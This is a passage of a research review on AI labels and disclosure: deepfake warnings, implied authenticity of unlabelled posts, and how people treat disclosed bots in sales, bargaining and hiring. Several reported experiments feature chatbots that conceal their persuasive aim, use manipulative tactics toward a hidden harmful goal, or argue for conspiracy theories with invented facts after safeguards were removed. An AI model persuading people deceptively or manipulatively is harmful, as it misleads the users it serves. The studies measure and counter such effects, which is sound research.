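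A vaguer warning that told viewers only that deepfakes exist lowered guilt ratings for the genuine version of the official's confession from 2.18 to 1.49, but did not make people significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic warnings, because they can reduce the influence of good evidence as well as bad.

Because the story was fictional, some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, just as filmgoers can believe a character is guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, though participants' written explanations showed no sign of it. The groups were also small. In the second experiment, only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning.

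Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness accused a politician. The warning also said that the content was "likely to be false", but participants who saw both the warning and the video still rated the politician as guiltier than those who had only read about the crash. In the second experiment, even combining a warning with an introduction describing the witness as a convicted fraudster removed only about half of the video's effect. These scenarios were fictional too, so even with larger samples, the experiments do not show how viewers would respond to a fake video of a real person.

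### Failed labels or sound arguments

Labelled AI messages could still persuade because people judge an argument by its content. A reader convinced by a case for paying college athletes has no obvious reason to reject it on learning that AI wrote it. Boissin and colleagues draw this conclusion from their experiment, in which the facts seemed to matter regardless of who presented them.

That can't explain the deepfakes' effect, because their content was worthless as evidence. Information can keep influencing people who know it is false or discredited, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. One explanation, which Spearing and colleagues apply to their results, is that a warning leaves a gap in a person's account of events. If the accusation is fake, people don't know who drove the car, so they fall back on the only suspect they remember.

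The null result for policy messages can therefore be interpreted in two ways. The label may have failed, because readers knew that the text came from a system that can produce persuasive claims with little effort and sometimes invents facts, yet they were no more cautious. Or readers may have behaved sensibly, because the researchers had corrected the errors and a sound argument is no worse because an AI wrote it. In that case, a label that reduced persuasion would have turned people against good arguments.

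The second reading assumes that readers can tell a good argument from a bad one, and often they can't. A reader who meets an unfamiliar statistic has to rely on its source, at least until they check it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. Most of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, although an automated fact-check found that 26.5 percent of the claims in them were false, compared with 11.8 percent in the arguments against.

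When the researchers instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall was still 11.0. People seem to respond to evidence, since a false theory is hard to support without inventing some. But they have trouble spotting invented evidence, and an AI label doesn't help, because it would appear on honest and dishonest chatbots alike. Costello and colleagues did not vary any label, so their results are direct evidence about readers' judgement but not about labels.

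An experiment with a misleading article comes closer to testing a labelled false argument. In Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a warning that generative AI makes errors did not alone reduce the article's effect on people's reasoning. The warning and a later correction of the article's content together eliminated the effect. This supports the first reading, at least for a general notice about AI.

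### Warnings about purpose

Some notices do weaken persuasion, which shows that people who know they are reading or talking to an AI can resist being persuaded. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the notice that revealed a chatbot's purpose and instructions cut the chatbot's influence by about half. People who read the instructions, which told the chatbot to conceal its persuasive goal, wrote slightly more messages and reported thinking of more counterarguments.

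Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, obtained a similar reduction without revealing anything about the particular chatbot. They told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. This cut the change in political attitudes by about 48 percent. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference.

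The warning did not significantly lower participants' trust in generative AI. This is the reverse of the result for the flattering chatbot, where trust fell but influence hardly changed. One measure covered trust in a particular chatbot and the other covered trust in generative AI in general. Even so, a platform can't tell from surveys of users' trust whether a label has made its agents less influential.

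More specific warnings may work even better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim. For some, the interface marked manipulative tactics in individual replies and explained what the chatbot would gain from them. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without these notices. Unlike the banner about flattery, the notices pointed to particular sentences in the person's own conversation, which may have made it harder to assume that the risk applied only to others.

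Resistance can also leave people misinformed when the AI is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful while correcting economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, that is, beliefs at odds with the consensus among economists. A message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party reduced the correction by 28 percent. Among people who had held a misconception strongly, 34.4 percent of those who did not see the message abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who did.

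However, a warning need not weaken accurate corrections. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce how much it lowered their belief in conspiracy theories. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, an estimated 1.8 points less than without the warning. Suspicion may weaken the effect of good evidence less than that of political argument. But the 1.8-point estimate is imprecise, and the warning could have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points, or more than half.

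### Comparing sound and unsound arguments

Telling a failed label from sensible readers requires an experiment that varies both the label and the quality of the argument. Researchers could write two messages for the same side of the same question, matched in length and tone, one with accurate evidence and the other with invented evidence. Half of each group would see an AI label. The label's contribution to discernment is then

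(*S*₁ − *U*₁) − (*S*₀ − *U*₀),

where *S* is the average shift in opinion after the sound message, *U* is the shift after the unsound one, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the label.

Suppose both messages move opinion by 12 points without a label. If the label cuts the shift to 11 points for the sound message and 5 for the unsound one, the difference between the shifts is 6 points, and readers have become more discerning. If it cuts both shifts to 6 points, the difference is 0, and readers have become warier but no better at judging arguments. If neither shift changes, the label has not protected readers from the invented evidence, and the null result for the sound message was not a sign of good judgement.

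For the label to add information, some participants who don't see it would need to be unaware that an AI wrote the message. Questioning participants again some weeks later would test whether memory matters. If people remember an argument longer than its label, the labelled messages should regain influence over time. Half the participants could also see the label after reading instead of before. People who learn the source first can examine the claims as they read, while those who learn it afterwards have to revise an opinion they have already formed.

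## What labelling some items does to the items left unlabelled

Labels also affect how people see unlabelled accounts and posts. When a platform labels some of its automated accounts, users may conclude that the unlabelled accounts belong to people. A missing label is some evidence of that, but users can easily overestimate how strong the evidence is.

### What a missing label reveals about origin

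Suppose that a share *p* of a platform's accounts are AI agents and that a share *s* of those agents carry a label. This share is the label's coverage. Suppose also that no human account carries a label by mistake. Then *p*(1 − *s*) of all accounts are agents without a label and 1 − *p* are humans, so the chance that an unlabelled account is an agent is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*].

On a platform with 100 accounts, of which 20 are agents, a user who picks an account at random has a 20 percent chance of picking an agent. If 10 of the agents then get a label, 90 accounts remain without one and 10 of those are agents, so the chance for an unlabelled account falls to 11 percent. A user who now feels surer that an unlabelled account is human has reasoned correctly. The chance falls further as coverage rises:

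| Coverage | Unlabelled agents | All unlabelled accounts | Chance that an unlabelled account is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 25% | 15 | 95 | 16% |
| 50% | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| 75% | 5 | 85 | 6% |
| 90% | 2 | 82 | 2% |
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 0% |

Users who overestimate the share of agents that a platform labels will underestimate the chance that an unlabelled account is an agent. Someone who sees 10 labels among the 100 accounts and believes that the platform labels 90 percent of its agents will infer that there are about 11 agents, only one of them unlabelled. They will put the chance that an unlabelled account is an agent at about 1 percent, when it is really 11 percent.

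Labels can also make people more suspicious of unlabelled accounts. A user who had assumed that only 5 percent of 100 accounts were agents would realize this was too low if 10 accounts carried labels. If they correctly guessed that half the agents were labelled, they would put the chance that an unlabelled account is an agent at 11 percent, more than double their earlier estimate. The effect of labelling on trust in unlabelled accounts therefore depends partly on what people believed beforehand.

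### Why origin is a poor guide to truth

A missing label is much weaker evidence that a post is true than that its author is human. Suppose 80 humans and 20 agents post equally often, and 10 percent of the humans' posts and 30 percent of the agents' posts are false. Then 14 percent of all posts are false. If the platform labels half of the agents at random, about 12 percent of posts from unlabelled accounts are false, so users have reason to trust those posts only slightly more. If agents were as accurate as humans, a missing label would give users no reason to trust a post more.

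Operators of honest agents are probably more willing to label them. Suppose that the 10 labelled agents are as accurate as the humans, while half of what the 10 unlabelled agents post is false. The overall share of false posts is still 14 percent, but among unlabelled accounts it is now 14.4 percent. An unlabelled account is therefore more likely to be human than before labelling, but its posts are slightly less likely to be accurate.

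### Fact-check warnings on some false headlines

Research on this problem began with fact-checkers' warnings rather than AI labels. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) gave that name to the rise in belief in unlabelled items when other items carry a warning. The paper begins with a model of a reader who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The reader starts with some belief that a headline is true and estimates how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and how often they make mistakes. Whatever those values are, the model predicts that the reader will believe a headline less if it has a warning and more if it doesn't, because a headline without a warning might have passed a check.

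To test this, they showed 24 political headlines, half of them true, to 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017. Some participants saw no warnings. For the others, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was then using. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of tagged headlines by 0.032. Untagged headlines were rated 0.011 more accurate (confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018), and the increase was about the same for true and false headlines.

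Among participants who explained what they thought a missing tag meant, 21.5 percent thought fact-checkers had verified the headline, and another 28.3 percent gave an answer other than verified or not yet checked.

On average, participants were right to believe untagged headlines more. Only false headlines were tagged, so 12 of the 18 untagged headlines were true, compared with 12 of the original 24. The harm was that the six untagged false headlines also gained credibility. AI labels differ from warnings because platforms put them on AI-made posts whether true or false, which removes both kinds from the unlabelled group.

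In a second experiment, in February 2019, researchers asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing, and told them that fact-checkers had examined 75 percent of the headlines. Without stamps, participants were willing to share 29.8 percent of the false headlines. When three quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp, participants were willing to share 16.1 percent of the stamped ones and 36.2 percent of the rest. Willingness to share true headlines rose from 40.9 to 44.5 percent. Even so, the stamps reduced average willingness to share false headlines, stamped and unstamped together, to about 21 percent.

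For another group, the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines. This slightly reversed the implied truth effect, as the odds of sharing an unstamped headline were about 20 percent lower than in the group without stamps. The model had predicted no change, because four false and four true headlines remained unstamped and a missing stamp therefore gave no clue to whether a headline was true.

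### AI labels on some pictures

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised the same worry about AI labels, asking whether they would create an "implied un-manipulated effect". Researchers now usually call this the implied authenticity effect, in which labelling some items as AI makes people more likely to believe that unlabelled items are human-made or real.

In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested how labelling some posts affects the unlabelled ones, in a preregistered study of 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, most of them about politics. Six showed news photographs of real events, and six showed pictures made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

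The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of about 290. One group saw no labels. The other two saw a label on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random. One of these groups saw "AI-generated", and the other saw "Misleading" with a line explaining that the post contained AI-made media and might mislead. Participants judged whether the event in each post's picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

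The "AI-generated" label lowered the ratings of labelled pictures by 0.091 (0.27 standard deviations) and the "Misleading" label by 0.093 (0.28 standard deviations). The two effects were statistically indistinguishable. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general warning and pay little attention to its wording. In American experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, by contrast, "Manipulated" lowered belief more than "AI-Generated" did.

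Ratings of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the direct effect. The standardised rise was 0.057 (confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This interval excludes both zero and 0.2, the conventional value for a small effect.

The rise would be welcome if it came only from the real photographs, since people would then be more willing to believe in events that happened. The estimated rise was 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, which was not. But the two estimates did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers had calculated the sample size they needed by assuming a direct effect of 15 percentage points, and they say the study is too small to determine where the rise came from.

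The estimate of 0.019 also pools the two labelled groups. Half of the people in those groups saw the word "Misleading", which, unlike "AI-generated", invites conclusions about truth, so a platform that uses only "AI-generated" could see a smaller spillover. The participants were also young and at ease online, with an average age of 31 and only four aged 65 or older. Older people with little internet experience might rely more on the absence of a label, or might not notice labels at all.

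### Replications and a null result

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports the German result with a much larger sample. In two survey experiments with 11,044 people who judged political news posts, labelling only some of the AI pictures made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

The evidence is mixed on whether labelling some items makes people more likely to believe claims in unlabelled ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found this effect for false claims beside ordinary, unlabelled photographs, but Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that misinformation in pictures may affect people differently from misinformation in text. A photograph can also seem to prove the claim beside it, so learning that it is probably not AI-made may affect belief more than learning that a person wrote a headline.

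Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) report the main null result for pictures in *It Works When It Works*. They found that labels on political images made people think humans had been less involved in creating them, but did not change how true people thought the images were. In a follow-up experiment, labels on some AI images had almost no total effect on how human-made later, unlabelled AI images seemed. According to the researchers, the labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and these two effects cancelled out.

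Arithmetic would lead one to expect this, because people learn from labels both that some AI content is missing from the unlabelled group and how common AI content is. A participant who expected few AI images could become more suspicious of unlabelled images, while one who expected many could become less so. The near-zero total effect is the firmer finding, because splitting it into separate pathways takes stronger assumptions than measuring it.

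Together, the experiments suggest that labelling some pictures probably has a small implied authenticity effect on the unlabelled ones, though not in every audience. Nobody has yet shown how large it is for posts in a real feed, where people see far more than 12 posts and may miss most of the labels.

### When partial labelling does more harm than good

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose weighing the benefit of labels against their spillover by using an estimate of coverage. Let *d* be the fall in belief in a labelled AI post and *g* the rise in belief in an unlabelled one. At coverage *s*, average belief in AI posts changes by

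−*sd* + (1 − *s*)*g*,

which is zero when *s* = *g* / (*d* + *g*). Below that coverage, labelling makes people believe AI posts more on average.

With the German estimates for AI pictures, *d* is about 0.092 and *g* is 0.011, so labels break even at about 11 percent coverage. If *g* is 0.019, the estimate for all unlabelled pictures, they break even at about 17 percent. The same calculation for false headlines in the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues gives 26 percent. Both experiments labelled half of the relevant items, so the labels had a net benefit in both. Audits of real platforms have found much more varied coverage, as discussed in a later section.

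These thresholds hold only if *d* and *g* stay the same at every level of coverage, which is unlikely. Where labels are rare, few people will see one and then draw conclusions from its absence on other items, so *g* should shrink. But a platform that advertises its labels widely and then applies few of them could keep *g* high, because users would believe that it labels nearly everything it should. The sum also leaves out real photographs, which people should believe more often.

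### Labels on mixed sets of profiles

The experiments above concern single posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing labels on accounts. They asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts after reading the hosts' profiles. Humans had written every profile, so any difference in trust came from participants' beliefs about who wrote them.

In their first experiment, Jakesch and colleagues told some participants that AI had written all ten host profiles and let the others believe that the hosts had. Average trust was 66.6 out of 100 in both groups. In the second, they told everyone that AI had written some of the profiles, without saying which. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. In these experiments, people distrusted hosts whose profiles they believed to be AI-written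 only when they thought that the set also contained human-written ones. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect.

The third experiment used 15 profiles that earlier raters had thought sounded like AI and 15 that had sounded human. The final sample was 208 participants, each of whom rated five profiles of each kind. A control group believed that the hosts had written everything. Another group saw "generated profile" above the AI-sounding profiles and "regular profile" above the others. Another knew that the set was mixed but saw no labels.

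In the control group, the AI-sounding profiles scored 71.1 and the human-sounding ones 69.3. With labels, the AI-sounding profiles scored about 68.7 and the human-sounding ones about 71.3. Discussion of the Replicant Effect mostly concerns the fall for AI profiles, but the 2-point rise for human ones corresponds to the implied authenticity effect. The rise was not statistically significant. It is about the same size as the German rise of 0.019 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the sample is too small to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

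Participants complained that AI-written profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, and some resented the host for being lazy. They rarely complained that the profiles might be inaccurate. Resenting a lack of effort makes sense only if other hosts have made the effort, which may be why the penalty disappeared when every profile appeared to come from AI. The penalty for labelling an account could therefore be different on a platform where most accounts are agents than on one where most are human. But the Airbnb hosts were people using AI to describe themselves, so the result may not hold for accounts that an agent runs on its own.

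### Labelling more of the AI content

The implied authenticity effect comes from gaps in labelling, so the simplest remedy is to close them. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend labelling as much AI content as possible. In the example with 20 agents, raising coverage from 50 to 90 percent cuts the number of unlabelled agents from ten to two.

This remedy depends on platforms finding agents whose operators want to hide them. Those operators also gain more from hiding as coverage rises, because a larger share of unlabelled accounts are human. That share is 89 percent at 50 percent coverage and 98 percent at 90 percent coverage. Höltervennhoff and colleagues warn that people spreading misinformation might evade labels on purpose to make it more credible. Higher coverage would mean that fewer agents deceive users, but each agent that escaped labelling would be more convincing.

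Labelling every AI-generated item would not stop people from mistaking an AI label for a verdict on truth. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, belief in false claims beside human-made photographs was not significantly lower among people who saw only correct labels than among those who saw some wrong ones. A perfect system would leave those photographs unlabelled.

### Marking human work

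Another proposal is to mark human-made items as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a label such as "Human-made", modelled on the "TRUE" stamp. Höltervennhoff and colleagues propose certifying authentic material and point to YouTube, which shows the notice "Captured with a camera" when a video's signed record of origin confirms it.

The effect on unmarked accounts depends on how many humans get a mark. If a share *h* of human accounts carry one, the chance that an account with neither mark is an agent becomes

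*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)].

If a platform has 20 agents and 80 humans and marks half of each, 10 agents and 40 humans remain unmarked, so the chance that an unmarked account is an agent is still 20 percent. A missing mark is uninformative whenever the same share of humans and agents is marked (*h* = *s*). For this reason, the same was true of a missing stamp when three quarters of both true and false headlines were stamped.

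If human marks become much more common than agent labels, people without a mark suffer. Suppose a platform has 80 humans and 20 agents, and 90 percent of the humans have a mark while half of the agents have a label. The accounts with neither would be 8 humans and 10 agents. Those humans might have older cameras or might not want to prove their identity. Other users would have good reason to distrust these accounts as a group, but would often be wrong about individual ones.

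A human mark is also useful only if agents can't get one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* supports marking human work but shows why the marks must be accurate. Thirty people looked at real and AI-made faces labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human", or left unlabelled. Their brain responses showed no clear difference between real and AI-made faces, so they had little to help them notice a wrong label. The response linked to re-evaluation was stronger when a label contradicted a face's origin. However, earlier viewers had agreed that the AI faces used in the experiment looked artificial, and a false "Made by a human" label on a more convincing face might not prompt re-evaluation.

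### Marking what nobody has checked

A platform could also tag unexamined items "not checked". Pennycook and colleagues told the group that saw both stamps that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines, though they put no tag on those headlines. Sharing fell slightly in that group, which suggests that a visible tag would remove the implied truth effect but also make people a little less willing to share true headlines that fact-checkers hadn't reached.

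This approach works only if checking can produce a definite answer. Fact-checkers can often establish that a headline is true, but a detector that finds no sign of AI in a text has not shown that a person wrote it. A platform would have to either mark such text as human and sometimes be wrong, or label nearly everything "not checked". People would probably soon stop noticing a tag that appeared on most of their feed.

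### Telling people what the labels miss

The easiest remedy is to tell users that labelling is incomplete, so that they stop overestimating how much it covers. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to make clear that an AI label is not evidence of misinformation, and they call for research on whether knowing about the side effects of labelling would prevent them. The "FALSE" stamp experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, because the implied truth effect appeared even though the researchers told participants that an unstamped headline might be either true or unchecked. But most of the unstamped headlines were true, so even participants who understood the explanation would have trusted them more.

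*UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on refining behavioural experiments with simulations, describes a more direct test for AI labels. Respondents imagine a platform that automatically labels AI content, and half read an explanation that its detector can miss AI posts and wrongly label human ones. All respondents then judge how likely the same four posts are to be AI-generated, how accurate and trustworthy they are, and whether they would share or verify them. Learning about missed posts should make people more suspicious of unlabelled items, and learning about false alarms should make them less suspicious of labelled ones. The design can't separate these effects because the explanation mentions both kinds of error.

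Telling users that some items are AI-written can also make them suspect the wrong people. In the third Airbnb experiment, some participants knew that the set was mixed but saw no labels. Relative to the human-sounding profiles, they trusted the AI-sounding ones 3.1 points less than the control group did, although people had written all of those profiles. Their comments showed that they took a chatty style and personal details as signs of a human writer, and lists of facts as signs of AI. If a platform told users to expect hidden agents, they could also come to trust people who write stiffly less.

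Giving a figure might work better than a general warning, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues call for research on stating the risk of mislabelling as a number. A user who knew that a platform labelled 50 percent of its agents and saw 10 labels among 100 accounts could work out that about 10 of the other 90 were agents. To give that percentage, the platform would need to estimate how many agents it had missed. It could have people closely examine a random sample of unlabelled accounts, though the agents that best imitate humans would still be the hardest to find.

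## Experiments in which people deal with a machine that says it is one

Experiments on interaction disclosure can directly record whether people who know that an account is an AI agent will talk to it, buy from it or make a deal with it, by counting responses, purchases and money won. Interest in these experiments grew after Google introduced Duplex, a phone assistant that booked restaurant tables with "ums" and "ahs" that made it sound human. Critics called it deceitful, as Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues recount in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). Companies then had reason to ask how much business they would lose if such a machine identified itself.

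### Two experiments from 2019

The best-known experiment is *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo of Temple University and three colleagues. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a highly structured sales call from either a person or a chatbot. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, some customers never learned that the caller was a chatbot, while others learned it at the start of the conversation, after the conversation, or after they had bought something.

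The undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent, so a chatbot that sold to 10 customers in 100 while passing as human would sell to about 2 after identifying itself. By these figures, the disclosed chatbot sold about four fifths as much as an inexperienced worker.

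Calls also became much shorter. Customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a bias against machines, because disclosure didn't change the chatbot's competence. But being good at selling doesn't make a chatbot useful to the customer. A company can make automated calls at almost no extra cost, so people who stay on the line can expect more such calls. Hanging up on an unsolicited sales call from a machine may be sensible even if the machine talks well.

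Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues studied a game in which the human player also stood to gain, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. They had 698 people each play at least 50 rounds with one partner, either another person or a bot. They told about half of the participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

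The bot used a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished persistent defection. People cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with humans. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. People therefore cooperated more with a bot that passed as human than with a real human, and less with a disclosed bot. By the end of the game, they cooperated with the disclosed bot as much as with humans, but only because cooperation between humans had declined.

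The penalty for disclosure lasted all 50 rounds. Telling another 190 people that they would do better by treating the bot as if it were human made no difference. Part of the lasting penalty may come from how the bot's learning algorithm reacted to players' early distrust. When a partner defected, the algorithm lowered its target payoff, which made it less likely to seek mutual cooperation. Disclosed bots met more defection and ended up with lower targets.

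Neither system much resembles a current agent, which can hold an open-ended conversation. One followed a tightly structured sales call, and the other sent only moves in a game. The customers also had less experience with AI than people have now, and Luo and colleagues found that such experience reduced the disclosure penalty. The 80 percent fall is therefore a poor forecast for a current sales agent, though newer experiments still find penalties in some settings.

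### Freight calls, cloned voices and group chats

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) tested disclosure on calls from YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to calls from different versions of a chatbot, which asked whether the driver still ran a particular route and could take a load. One version opened by introducing itself as "an AI customer service". Others used interjections such as "well" and "super", filler words such as "that, uh", or both.

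The table gives the differences from plain calls without disclosure, in percentage points:

| Version of the call | Driver responded | Driver intended to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Filler words | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, filler words and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

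About 85 percent of drivers responded to the plain call, so disclosure alone reduced responses by roughly one in eight. It did not reduce the share of drivers who intended to take the load, so the drivers it put off may mostly have been ones who would have turned the load down anyway.

When the chatbot also used interjections and filler words, disclosure reduced responses by 5.5 points, half as much as in plain calls, and did not reduce interest in the load. Xu and colleagues conclude that a human-like manner may offset the negative effect of disclosure. The offset was only partial, since the chatbot that spoke the same way but hid its identity got more responses. The result is also awkward for disclosure rules, because the platform compensated for disclosure by adding the same hesitations that had made Duplex controversial.

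In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Scott Schanke, Gordon Burtch and Gautam Ray found no evidence that disclosing a voice chatbot weakens the trust it gains by cloning a person's voice. Participants played an investment game, which measures trust by whether a player will risk money on a partner. The partner was a chatbot that spoke either in a clone of the participant's voice or in another voice. People trusted the cloned voice significantly more, partly because it made the partner seem similar to them. An openly labelled sales agent could therefore still gain trust by imitating its customer's voice, so a rule that requires only disclosure would not prevent this kind of manipulation.

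*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports a similar result from live group discussions. Groups of four or five people discussed for ten minutes whether health care should use AI. A bot called Alex compared the discussion with a list of arguments and raised a missing one after two, five and eight minutes. In the second study, with 2,611 participants, Alex appeared as a participant or a moderator, with or without "AI" in its title. On average, groups with no bot raised 15.4 distinct arguments, compared with 17.4 in groups with "Alex (Moderator)" and 16.6 in groups with "Alex (AI Moderator)".

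The number of arguments each participant raised did not differ significantly between the two moderators. The AI label may have removed some of the moderator's authority, because without the label a moderator prompted significantly more arguments than an ordinary participant did, while the two AI versions did not differ significantly. Vuk and colleagues suggest that people may care less than expected about who raised an argument, or may be getting used to AI. The bot also only asked people to consider a point, which gave them little reason to resist it.

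### Bargaining and choosing partners

Being taken for an AI can put people at a greater disadvantage when a group divides money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, 2,234 Americans in groups of three had up to two minutes per round to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. The players labeled as AI were really people, and no player knew which label the others saw for them.

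In mixed groups, players presented as AI earned 18 percent less per round than those presented as human. They joined 83.5 percent of final deals, compared with 88.2 percent for the others, but worse terms accounted for most of the earnings gap. The "AI" players earned less even in deals that all three players had accepted. When human players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

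In half of the conditions, the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. The gap was £0.148 per round with this description and £0.160 when the AI appeared to act for itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results do not quite rule out a small benefit from representing a person. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes related research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when they were unsure. A person who sends an openly labelled agent to negotiate may therefore be worse off because of the label.

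The gap in the bargaining game did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. Players had little chance to learn that the "AI" was better than they expected, because it was actually a person who bargained like anyone else. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants, who played with real bots and had much more to learn about them. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points questioned two candidates, then either kept the points or invested them in one candidate. Some candidates were people, and others were bots running on GPT-4o. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return.

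In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. Selectors who did not know which candidates were bots chose humans in 45 percent of rounds and bots in 41 percent. Selectors did not connect the bots' generosity with their longer messages, and credited some of it to humans. They made the most profitable choice in 57.5 percent of rounds, compared with 67.7 percent in groups without bots. Choosing whichever candidate wrote the longer reply would have been right about 75 percent of the time.

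Selectors at first avoided candidates that were disclosed as bots. But the label also let them track separately what bots and humans returned, and they came to prefer the bots. A third experiment with twice as many rounds broadly confirmed this. Here, hiding the bots' identity left the people it was supposed to benefit worse off. Jiang and colleagues deliberately used generous, consistent bots. If the bots had been stingy, the same label could equally have helped selectors learn to avoid them.

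Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found no such recovery, perhaps because players had less chance to notice a difference between the bot and a human. Each player had only one partner, so they could not compare the two, and the bot's advantage in getting players to cooperate was only 5 points.

### Selling and hiring with language-model agents

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of a sales agent on 100 commercial websites from May to September 2026. Tannenbaum's company sells the agent, a language model trained on millions of commercial conversations. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to the company's agent, an agent running on a general-purpose model, or no AI agent. Both agents introduced themselves with the words "I'm an AI shopping assistant". The company's agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent compared with no agent (confidence interval 5.1 to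 14.9).

On 20 sites with staffed live chat, 11.26 percent of visitors who chatted with the company's AI agent made a purchase or became a customer lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with human staff. This is far from the collapse in the 2019 sales calls, but the settings differ greatly. These visitors had come to a shop and could ask for help, while Tannenbaum describes the 2019 calls as offers to renew loans.

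The trial also can't measure how disclosure affected sales, because no version of the agent hid its identity. The comparison with human staff counts only visitors who sent a message, and the label could affect who does that. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 visitors chat with a human and 11 of them buy. If an AI greeting puts off half of those 100 and 5 or 6 of the remaining 50 buy, the purchase rate among those who chat is about the same, but the AI makes half as many sales. The gain over having no agent is stronger evidence because it counts every visitor. It shows that an openly labelled AI can sell, though one that hid its identity might have sold more.

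Job interviews give the clearest sign that some people prefer to deal with a machine. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then judged the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, and the people hired were no less productive. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main comparison covers 53,660 applicants, and 18 percent more of those interviewed by AI started the job and stayed at least a month.

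A third group of applicants could choose their interviewer, and nearly four in five picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, which gives convenience as a possible reason. Technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI's interviews. Applicants also rated the AI as less natural, so many of them evidently preferred it without finding it human-like.

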